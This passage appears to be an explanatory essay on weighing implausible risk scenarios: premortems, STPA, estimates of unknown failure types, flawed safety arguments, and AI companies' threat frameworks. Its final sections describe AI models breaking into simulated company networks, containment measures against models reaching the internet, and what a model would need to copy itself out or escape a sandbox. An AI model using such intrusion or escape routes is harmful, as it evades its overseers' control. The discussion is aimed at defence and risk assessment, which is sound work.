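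Refloating the fleet was reasonable, since thousands of people had come to practise for three weeks and would otherwise have had little to do. The restrictions are harder to defend. The military conceded in its final report that the restrictions eventually made the outcome scripted, and a scripted American victory is no evidence that the American plan works. Van Riper's victory doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed either, but it gave the Navy a specific question to answer, which was how many missiles a fleet near the shore can stop at once.

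People also hold back their own scenarios because they don't want to look silly or disloyal. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a *premortem* to get around this. Before a project begins, its leader asks the team to imagine that it has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading them out. Nobody has to claim the failure is likely, so the team can consider a contingency before judging its probability, which breaks Schelling's circle.

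The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), Klein cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as finding that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The study, *Back to the Future*, examined the number and kind of reasons people gave for an event, but did not test whether those reasons were correct. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they treated the event as certain. Placing the event in the past rather than the future made little difference.

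A longer list is still useful because people leave a lot off their lists. But concrete details make stories more convincing than they should be, so a team needs to check what a premortem produces before believing it.

### Movie plots

In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), the security specialist Bruce Schneier says he thinks people spend far too much on "movie-plot threats", strange and very specific scenarios such as terrorists spreading germs from crop dusters or poisoning the milk supply. Some of these attacks could happen, but there are too many possible plots to block them all, and a defence against one is wasted if the terrorists choose another. Schneier would spend the money on intelligence and investigation, which can catch plotters whatever they are planning, and on emergency services, which help whatever has happened.

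The evidence on metal detectors broadly supports him, and so does the example of the bank and the museum. If the town spent the guard's wages on faster police who recovered half of whatever the gang stole, the expected loss would be £4 million. That beats the £4.8 million with a guard always at the bank, although the guard protects the bank much better than the police do. (A guard who moves around unpredictably still does best, at £3.4 million.)

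However, Schneier's objection is to paying for defences against particular plots, and a red team can use a plot without doing that. Clarke's exercise was a movie plot, and he told the Commission that his concern about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's thrillers than from intelligence warnings. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist ever planned to fly a Learjet from Atlanta to Washington, but the missing link to the President would have mattered for almost any hijacked plane near the capital. The scenario could reveal that weakness even if it was almost certain never to happen.

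Before paying for a repair, an owner can ask how many other attack paths it would block. Extra guards around Learjets in Atlanta would block only one. A fast way to get the President's decision would help with a whole class of attacks. So would most of the changes that the Commission thinks a serious study of suicide hijacking could have suggested, such as searching the passengers the computer selected. A red team's report is most useful when it describes the weakness separately from the story that led to it, so that readers can't dismiss the weakness because the story sounds absurd.

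A red team can also waste money. It nearly always finds something, and an owner who fixes every flaw in the order it is reported may neglect more obvious ways in. Verizon's figures on data breaches suggest that many organisations haven't fixed publicly listed flaws.

### When searching becomes cheap

When a red team gets into a large system, the owner learns more from how much effort it took than from the fact that it succeeded, because large systems nearly always have gaps. That effort is an estimate of *c*/*q*, the average effort per success. AI has recently made *c*/*q* very low for company networks.

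The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether AI models can break into them. Earlier ranges had a weak path built in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest range so far, which has stronger security and no planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI and a security firm spent five months building it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest cost about $50.

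Progress has been quick. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI reported that the first model to complete an easier range, in April, did so in only 3 of 10 attempts.

The models had some advantages over a real attacker. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. An alert security team would probably have made the attack harder, perhaps much harder. But the builders were specialists trying to leave no way in, and the models still found unintended paths.

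Suppose a small firm's records are worth $5,000 to a criminal, and a human expert would charge $20,000 to find a way into its network. The firm is fairly safe, even with serious flaws, because nobody will pay for the search. If a model can do the same work for $168, the firm loses that protection although its network hasn't changed. Anyone who had estimated the firm's risk from its past record would have mistaken flaws that were expensive to find for improbable routes of attack.

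Models can also find unknown flaws outside simulated networks. The security company Irregular tests them on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate on hard challenges of 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

Criminals have so far had little need for obscure paths. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none exploited new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects more trouble from old flaws that organisations have "tolerated for far too long" and that attackers can now find on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).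 Obscure paths should become more attractive as organisations fix the familiar ones.

Defenders can run the same search, with the advantage of authorised access. Over two weeks, AISI used several models to examine a test version of its own research platform and found a previously unknown error that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar trial across nine British government organisations. It produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each. Some were already known and under control, but others were new and critical. The organisations have fixed all the critical ones.

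But repairs take weeks, so an owner who starts searching when an attacker does may find the flaw just as quickly and still fix it too late.

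## How to weigh a scenario that looks implausible

When a search turns up hundreds of weaknesses in two weeks, somebody has to decide which to fix first, and many will come with a far-fetched story about the harm they could do. Anyone who ranks the stories by how believable they sound is confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable, as Schelling warned. Ranking them by estimated probability is better in principle, but people are bad at judging how probable a single story is, and no ranking includes paths nobody has thought of. A planner can avoid much of this trouble by waiting until late in the process to estimate how probable each story is.

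### From the loss back to the story

The mechanisms behind contrived-looking disasters suggest working in this order:

1. Start from a loss that would matter.
2. Group the failure paths that lead to it by the defences that would stop them.
3. Estimate how likely each group is before estimating any single path in it.
4. Add an explicit share for paths that nobody has listed.
5. Choose defences by how much of the total risk they remove for their cost.

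Suppose a nurse sends a hospital manager this scenario:

> The aquarium in the waiting room cracks overnight. The water runs down a cable duct into the basement and knocks out the mains switchboard and the emergency generator's switchgear together.

The loss that matters here is that the intensive-care ward goes without power for long enough to endanger patients. The mains supply fails about three times a year, and the generator fails to take over about once in 200 attempts, which gives 0.015 losses a year. Records from similar buildings suggest that water or fire in the basement would disable both supplies about once a century. (For events this rare, the yearly rate is practically the same as the yearly probability.)

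| Group of paths | What would stop them | Losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mains fails and the generator does not take over | Testing and servicing the generator | 0.015 |
| Water or fire in the basement disables both supplies | Moving one set of switchgear elsewhere | 0.01 |
| An electrician switches off the wrong circuit | Clear labels and a second check | 0.0005 |
| Paths nobody has listed | Only defences that work whatever the cause | 0.0045 |
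| Total | | 0.03 |

The aquarium belongs in the second row with burst pipes and river floods, because the same defence would stop all of them. If the manager had grouped the paths by cause, the aquarium might have ended up alone under "other". The manager guesses that the aquarium would cause the loss about once in 500 years, or 0.002 a year. That guess could be badly wrong without affecting the figure for the row, since the records cover leaks of every kind.

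The last row is the hardest to fill in. The experiments with incomplete fault trees showed that people estimate it poorly by intuition, so the manager needs another source for the number.

### Starting from an unsafe state

Engineers have a more formal way to begin with the loss, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts look for unsafe states of the whole system and for the commands that could produce them. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) contrast this with methods that follow a chain of failures and put barriers between the links. They count the Swiss cheese model among these methods, and object that some accidents happen without any component failing.

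One of their examples is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft on the runway but is dangerous in the air, so the system blocked it until switches registered weight on the wheels. This landing was soft, with a crosswind, and the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and called for high engine power to stop sooner. The engines pushed the aircraft forwards instead, and it eventually hit a highway embankment.

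Anyone who had proposed that sequence beforehand would have seemed inventive. STPA reaches the same weakness through duller questions, in four steps.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. "The aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" is a hazard. "Brake failure" is one possible cause, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes analysts overlook others. They advise grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, which keeps the list short no matter how many scenarios people can imagine. Analysts also derive a constraint from each hazard, such as a minimum deceleration after landing.

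The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. For the wheel brakes, pilots set an automatic controller, the controller commands the brakes, and sensors report the speed of the wheels and the weight on them. The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas hold that there are only four ways:

| Problem with the command | Example for the automatic brakes |
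|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No braking after landing |
| Given when it is unsafe | Braking during a normal takeoff |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Finally, the analysts work out why each problem might arise. For the Tupolev's reversers, the first row leads them to ask how an aircraft could be on the ground while its sensors indicate it is flying. An engineer can answer that without thinking of a crosswind in Moscow.

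The opposite error destroyed the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the error back through the control loop. The computer shut off the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres up because it had received a signal that the lander had touched down. Vibration from the unfolding legs had caused the signal. Leveson and Thomas add that engineers knew the legs would produce false signals, but nobody had put this into the software's requirements.

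STPA finds scenarios but does not weigh them. Analysts assume the worst case and keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard already covers it. That makes sense for a designer who can still remove the problem cheaply, but a manager with a fixed budget also needs to know which problems are likely. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. However, Leveson developed the method, and a longer list is only useful to someone who can rank it.

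In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to an AI coding agent inside an imaginary AI company. One unsafe command they identified was a shutdown order that comes after the agent has done harm. A slow approval procedure or a warning stuck in a queue could cause this without anything breaking. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly notes that an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because the necessary operating data are not public. They also accept that other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

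### Types of incident seen only once

Biologists have a problem much like the last row of the hospital's table when they want to know how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published a simple estimate and credited the central formula to Alan Turing:

*chance that the next one is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / total number seen*

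Suppose the hospital and its neighbours have logged 200 power incidents, most of them harmless, and 30 types of incident appear in the log only once. The estimate is that 30/200, or about 15 percent, of the next incidents will be of a new type. To see why, imagine that any one of the logged incidents had come last. It would have been new only if no other incident in the log was of its type, which is true of 30 of the 200.

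To fill in the last row, the manager started with the three listed groups, which add up to 0.0255 losses a year. If they make up 85 percent of the total, the total is 0.0255/0.85 = 0.03, which leaves 0.0045 for paths nobody has listed. The calculation assumes that incidents of a new type are no more likely than familiar ones to end in a loss of power. That is probably optimistic, since nobody has prepared for new types.

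The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If we classified incidents by every detail, all 200 in the log would be unique and the estimate would be 100 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a practical definition, in which a failure is new if the existing fixes would not have dealt with it. Two incidents are then of the same type when the same defence would stop both, which fits the second step of the procedure.

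The formula assumes that incidents are independent random draws from an unchanging mix of types and that the log records every occurrence. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses the estimate for software faults and warns against applying it to a list with one entry per fault, since every fault would then appear exactly once.

Their estimate is a conservative upper bound only on average. In one of their simulations, 25 users ran into faults drawn at random from 20 equally common ones. The estimate averaged 29 percent and the true chance of a new fault averaged 28 percent, but the estimate was too low in 47 percent of the runs. A manager should therefore add a margin to the 15 percent. The margin should be bigger if someone recalculates after each incident and stops looking for trouble once the number is low enough, because a run of luck could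 produce a low number. Li and colleagues derive a bound that allows for such repeated checking.

Rare catastrophes are a more serious problem, because the formula estimates how often new types of incident will occur but not how severe they will be. Suppose one power incident in 1,000 is of a type that would kill everyone on the ward. The chance that none of the first 200 incidents is of that type is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. The log could easily contain no type that had occurred exactly once, and the formula would then estimate a zero chance of a new type even though the deadliest had yet to occur.

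Clean test results have the same weakness. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a case in which an AI model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts. If harm rates of once in 100 prompts and once in 200 seemed equally likely beforehand, this result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If the two rates are instead once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, the probability of the higher one falls only to about 44 percent. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds of the higher rate against one half as high.

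A search aimed at the weakness can do better. Kaur, who works for a security company, imagines a search that would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. If that search failed, a 50 percent suspicion that a system is unsafe would fall to 10 percent. Kaur made up these two rates for illustration, and the real ones are hard to know.

Good's formula assumes random draws, but attackers don't choose their methods at random. *STADS* (2018) applies the formula to programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. The resulting estimate describes those inputs and, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out, not what ordinary users do. It applies even less to a burglar or a spy, who may choose a path precisely because it has never appeared in anybody's log. The effort a capable red team needs to find a new way in is better evidence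 about attackers.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Some expert reports put the chance of a catastrophe so low that most of the remaining risk lies in the possibility that the experts have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard rule of probability:

*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

*X* means that the catastrophe happens, *A* means that the safety argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". A report can supply only *P(X | A)*, the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

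*P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001*

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Physicists make such mistakes too, even when lives depend on the answer. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction of one form of lithium. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

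The chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is much harder to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A flaw in an argument that something is safe does not show that it is dangerous. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Part of their case for safety was that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. Five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. If such collisions did destroy planets, only people on planets that had been lucky would be left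 to look at the evidence. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, which was lower than an influential earlier limit of two in a billion.

The safety arguments about black holes at a later machine, the Large Hadron Collider at CERN near Geneva, changed several times. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that this one might, under certain assumptions. A 2003 CERN report said that any black holes would evaporate, but a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it the following year. A 2008 paper relied on several arguments, including one based on the survival of certain dense stars. Johnson, a legal scholar, suggests that when the numbers are this uncertain,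 judges should examine who made the safety case, what they stood to gain and how complicated the reasoning is. This can help judges decide how far to trust a safety case, but it doesn't measure the danger of the experiment.

Ord and colleagues prefer the 2008 approach because if one argument is flawed, another may still hold. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example above, the overall risk would fall from about one in a million to about two in a billion. But arguments can fail from a common cause, just as generators can. If a tenth of each argument's possible flaws come from a shared assumption, the overall risk falls only to about one in 10 million. A second team that starts from the first team's model therefore adds much less assurance than one that starts from different evidence.

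### One story or the whole class

Back at the hospital, the nurse proposes a tray and a leak alarm under the aquarium, which would prevent 90 percent of the losses that start there. An engineer proposes a connection on an outside wall for a hired generator. It would often be too slow to help, but it would prevent a fifth of all losses, whatever had caused them. The yearly reductions are

*tray and alarm: 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0018*

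*outside connection: 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006*

The outside connection removes more than three times as much risk, although it works far less reliably. It would still remove more if the true risk of the whole class were 0.01 rather than 0.03, so the manager does not need an accurate estimate. The connection also gives some protection against paths that nobody has listed.

The tray and alarm are still better value if they cost less than 30 percent as much as the connection. If they cost £300 and the connection costs £30,000, they remove 30 times as much risk per pound, and the manager should buy them. They would also remove more total risk than the connection if the aquarium caused over 22 percent of all losses, since 90 percent of 22 percent is about a fifth. And they may be the only protection if the connection does not prevent losses that start with the aquarium.

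General measures are easy to overrate because nobody has to say which accidents they would prevent. Someone can claim that "more vigilance" would cut any class of accidents by a fifth. A manager who is told that an outside power connection would cut a ward's power failures by a fifth should therefore check it against several different causes, such as a dead generator, a flooded basement and a wrongly switched circuit. If the connection feeds the ward through the basement switchboard, it won't work in a flood, and the estimate of a fifth was too high.

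This arithmetic overstates the value of specific fixes against attackers, because attackers can switch targets, as the gang did when the guard stood at the bank. A manager without reliable numbers can instead count the groups of paths that each defence would affect, as an owner can with a red team's findings.

### How bad outcomes lower the bar

The manager would be right to worry more about a one-in-a-million chance of losing every patient than about the same chance of losing a day's laundry. Price (2023) generalizes this in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, arguing that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

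A simple calculation shows how the bar moves. Let *c* be the cost of examining a scenario, *f* the chance that the examination would lead someone to prevent the loss, and *L* the size of the loss. An examination is worth its cost when the scenario's probability *p* satisfies

*p > c / (f × L)*

If examining a scenario costs £2,000 and has a 1 in 10 chance of preventing the loss, a scenario that would cause a £10 million loss is worth examining when its probability is above 1 in 500. For a £10 billion loss, the threshold is 1 in 500,000.

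Price infers that people who want to dismiss a catastrophic risk bear a heavier burden of proof than people who want to take it seriously. This is persuasive for deciding whether to investigate a risk, which usually takes few resources, but less so when the proposed precaution is expensive or has dangers of its own, because *c* is then much larger. The rule also doesn't determine how probable the risk is. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the rate at about 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, the risk was serious even by ordinary standards.

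A very low bar also invites an objection known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for £2,000 and threatens to destroy a distant planet with a billion inhabitants if you refuse. You think the threat is very unlikely to be real, but the stranger keeps raising the number of inhabitants until the expected loss exceeds £2,000. If *L* can grow without limit, the bar falls towards zero, and anyone willing to make a large enough claim can take all your money.

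Price calls the objection reasonable and replies that, in practice, we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That may answer the objection for AI, but it doesn't settle what to do when the probability really is tiny and the loss enormous.

Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry about their own formula, which might seem to forbid dropping a pencil because the argument that pencils are harmless could be flawed. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, the world seems just as likely to end if you *don't* drop the pencil, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works well for pencils but less neatly for the mugger, whose threat is at least weak evidence that refusing is more dangerous.

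When a scenario looks implausible, it helps to ask what supports the probability assigned to it. During the argument over the Large Hadron Collider, the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed remarked that there was a minuscule chance of the machine making "dragons that might eat us up". Quantum mechanics allows some such chance of almost anything. Johnson objects that no critic had relied on a chance of that kind. The critics proposed a mechanism, in which the collider's unusually energetic collisions produced black holes, and physicists could investigate each step. The dragon scenario has no steps to investigate, and the same chance of dragons would be an equally strong objection to any other machine.

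A planner can therefore ignore the size of a claimed loss when setting priorities, unless some evidence supports the path to that loss. The mugger's second threat is a thousand times as large as the first but comes with no new evidence. This rule doesn't solve the philosophical puzzle, since even a weakly supported path could lead to a loss large enough to dominate the calculation, but it keeps most threats like the mugger's out of a threat model. It also prevents critics from misusing the flawed-argument formula to assign a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe to any activity because its safety case might be wrong.

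### Which strange stories to keep

Even well-supported stories take time. If a team has collected 1,000 strange scenarios and spends two working days on each, it has about nine years' work for one person, during which nobody is servicing the generator. A first look of fifteen minutes per scenario would take 250 hours, or less than seven weeks. The team needs questions that it can answer in those fifteen minutes, and any of these would be a reason to keep a scenario for now:

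- Has each step happened somewhere, even if never together?
- Does the story expose a weakness that other paths share?
- Could a cheap check rule it out?

Asking the first question would have kept the central sequence at Three Mile Island on the list, since all of it had already happened at Davis-Besse. It would also keep many harmless scenarios, such as a gull dropping a fish or an engineer getting stuck in a lift, because these things happen too. A scenario that passes only this test deserves a place in the right group and perhaps no further work. The team shouldn't drop a scenario just because it fails the test, since a hydrogen bomb once yielded twice what its designers expected, though none had done so before.

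The second question is usually the most useful. The aquarium story is worth keeping because it shows that the hospital's two power supplies meet in one basement. The hospital can investigate that even if the aquarium is removed.

If a scenario depends on a duct leading from the waiting room to the switchboards, somebody can walk downstairs and see whether there is one. If there isn't, the team can drop the scenario and record why, so that someone can reopen it if builders later add a duct. A check should be able to count either for or against the scenario. Asking a colleague whether it sounds realistic is also easy, but the answer mostly depends on what the colleague has heard of before.

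If a scenario fails all three tests, the team can normally drop it. Price's rule justifies an exception when the loss would be ruinous and the scenario has a definite mechanism. Someone should then spend more time looking for a step that could not happen or a defence that would stop it. If nobody finds either, the scenario stays on the list however silly it sounds, though that is no reason to think it likely.

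## Plausibility in AI threat models

Companies that build the most capable AI models face the hospital manager's problem with a much shorter log of incidents. Several publish a framework listing the dangers they test for and what they will do when a model becomes able to cause them. A danger left out of the framework may get no tests and no safeguards, so the rule for deciding which dangers to include matters a lot.

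### What it takes to get on the list

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability of its models if the ability creates a risk that meets five conditions:

- **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal pathway from the ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests can show how close a model is to having the ability.
- **Severe.** The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
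- **Net new.** Nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible would put it right.

Three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

"Plausible" is a lower bar for OpenAI than in ordinary speech, because OpenAI asks for a pathway to the harm but allows that pathway to look contrived. The officers who called the hijacked airliner in Positive Force 01 too unrealistic couldn't have rejected it under this condition, because anyone could list the steps. OpenAI also accepts that a new kind of risk may need significant safeguards before the harm has happened. The condition does exclude dangers with no described route, such as "a model much cleverer than its overseers finds some way round them".

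The other conditions probably exclude more abilities. OpenAI can put abilities that don't meet all five on a second list, called Research Categories, and study them without setting thresholds. In 2025 it put a model's ability to survive and copy itself on that list because it thought the threat models weren't mature enough. It had tracked persuasion until then, but put it on neither list. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole.

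The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thinks that dropping persuasion was a mistake. The only technical reason he could find was the last of the five conditions, since people can usually recover from being misled. His objection amounts to a scenario like this:

> A company's model can talk almost anyone into almost anything. The people who could withdraw it have spent months talking to it, and they see no reason to withdraw it.

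In this scenario, someone could reverse the harm at any time, but the people who would have to do it no longer want to. The scenario is plausible because it has an obvious pathway. It might still be rejected on the grounds that people could undo the damage, but that objection holds only if they would still be thinking clearly.

Mowshowitz also has a broader complaint about the second version of the framework, which dropped the first version's category for "unknown unknowns". He says OpenAI now deals with unknown dangers by revising the framework once they become known, and he considers defending only against moves one can lay out in detail "doomed". OpenAI chooses its safeguards in a similar way, by identifying the plausible ways a harm could come about, picking safeguards for each, and deciding how well each safeguard has to work.

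OpenAI partly addresses this by basing its thresholds on abilities rather than specific scenarios. One threshold is whether a model could help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model that crosses it needs safeguards whatever the novice intends, so the threshold covers a whole class of failures, including ones nobody has thought of. But this works only for abilities that OpenAI has decided to measure.

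The old "unknown unknowns" category had problems as well. Mowshowitz once scored GPT-4 Turbo on all five original categories, on a scale where 4 is critical. He gave this one about 2.2, his highest score. It is hard to think of a test that could have shown the right score was 1.5 or 3. A category like this is more useful as a reason to fund general defences than as something to measure.

### "Cannot rule out"

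OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework in 2026 but added other documents around it. The first, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to satisfy a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. Harmful manipulation is a category again, and loss of control has its own category. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

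"Foreseeable" leaves the same gap as "plausible", because nobody can foresee a path that nobody can describe. Another rule narrows the gap a little: OpenAI has treated a model as having reached a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

The rule made a difference with Astra, the model that later beat AISI's hardest cyber range. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, and it extended its monitoring of Astra the same day. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had enough evidence to place the model at that level, where it had never placed one before. Waiting for that evidence would have delayed the extra monitoring by more than three weeks. This puts Price's burden of proof into practice. However, the rule helps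 only where someone has already defined a threshold, because "we can't rule it out" is true of every danger nobody has defined.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out defences for the research, internal use and release stages. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that training now takes place without an internet connection. The job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. Like the cautious forester's firebreaks, these measures don't depend on anyone knowing how or why a model would try to get out.

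| What OpenAI relied on | What leads it to act | A path nobody has described |
|---|---|---|
| First Preparedness Framework | A high score in a listed category | Had a category of its own |
| Preparedness Framework of 2025 | A risk that meets the five conditions | Covered only if it uses a tracked ability |
| Frontier Governance Framework | A foreseeable risk, or a threshold that tests can't rule out | Much the same, with a wider safety margin |
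| Containment measures of November 2026 | Any frontier training run | Blocked if it needs the internet |

Other companies probably have this gap too. OpenAI drew its five conditions partly from Meta's framework and modelled some of its reports on Anthropic's, and Mowshowitz notes that several of his criticisms also apply to other companies.

### Does a warning need a story?

These drafting decisions depend on an older dispute about whether people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe are obliged to explain how it would happen.

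One side thinks not. A beginner who sits down against a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which move will do it, and any particular guess about the move will probably be wrong. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*, an essay on GreaterWrong, makes a related complaint about forecasts. Many of them, including a well-known report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, break one failure story into a series of claims that must all hold, and so risk missing dangers that don't fit the series. (The burglar with three ways through every step showed how much this can matter.)

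The beginner is confident of losing, however, because grandmasters have beaten beginners in countless recorded games. Without that record, "you will lose somehow" would be a bare assertion. AI now has the start of a similar record for breaking into networks. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, each broke into AISI's hardest cyber range, which had no planted way in. Anyone who had refused to believe the models could do this until somebody named the path would have been wrong. This is good evidence that a capable model can find a route when it looks for one. But AISI gave the models their goal, so the result is almost no evidence about whether a model would look without being told to.

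However, a claim that names no path to disaster is hard to test and harder to act on. If I tell a bridge owner only that the bridge will fall down somehow, the owner can't choose between dolphins, which protect the piers from ships, and a new coat of paint. If people respond to the closing of every named route by saying "there will be others", their argument can't be refuted, which should worry them. Kroll and colleagues go further and decline to discuss disasters from hypothetical future AI at all, because they think such talk distracts from how risk arises in particular existing systems.

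That restriction fits poorly with some of their own evidence. They argue that organisations underestimate risk partly because people have limited imagination about what could go wrong, since a system can often do more than its designers assume. A 15-metre wave at Fukushima was hypothetical in 2010. Still, their preference for real systems is good advice about where to look first.

A claim about many routes can be tested without a story. Suppose a red team escapes a company's sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted programs) with $200 worth of model use. The company closes that route, the team tries again, and they repeat this many times.

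| Attempt | Cost if there are many routes | Cost if there are few |
|---|---|---|
| First | $200 | $200 |
| Second | $230 | $1,500 |
| Third | $190 | $20,000 |
| Fourth | $220 | No way out found in a month |

I made these numbers up, but a company could collect real ones. If its results looked like the middle column, it should stop patching and change the design, for instance by cutting the sandbox off from the network. If they looked like the last column, the people who insisted there were many routes were wrong, at least for attackers no better than the red team. Neither conclusion requires anyone to describe a route in advance.

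Anyone who warns of an AI disaster can reasonably be expected to say what the possible routes to it have in common. For example, a model that copies itself out of a company needs a network connection, a computer to run on, and enough time before someone notices, whichever route it takes. Defences can target each of these requirements. The essay on GreaterWrong, although sceptical of tidy forecasts, similarly suggests that people who work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended) should have some scenario in mind that they are trying to prevent.

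### Embarrassing ways to fail

At the chemical plant, obscure accidents outnumbered obvious ones only once the defences stopped more than 99 percent of the obvious ones. If AI companies' defences stop a much smaller share of obvious failures, the next serious failure will probably be one that somebody has already described.

*AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* ranks possible catastrophes by how embarrassing it would be to let them happen. One near the top involves a terrorist who gets scientific help from a model, either by tricking it past its refusals or because its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) have leaked. Developers are already working on this, so the essay sums up a failure to prevent it as "we weren't even trying". A slightly less embarrassing catastrophe involves a model that imitates an angry person too well and does something terrible, after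 people have spent years laughing off smaller outbursts.

Easy problems can still go unsolved, because it may take only one careless developer. Suppose that 50 teams are each in a position to make some catastrophic mistake, and that each has a 99 percent chance of spotting it in time. The chance that at least one team misses it is

*1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39*

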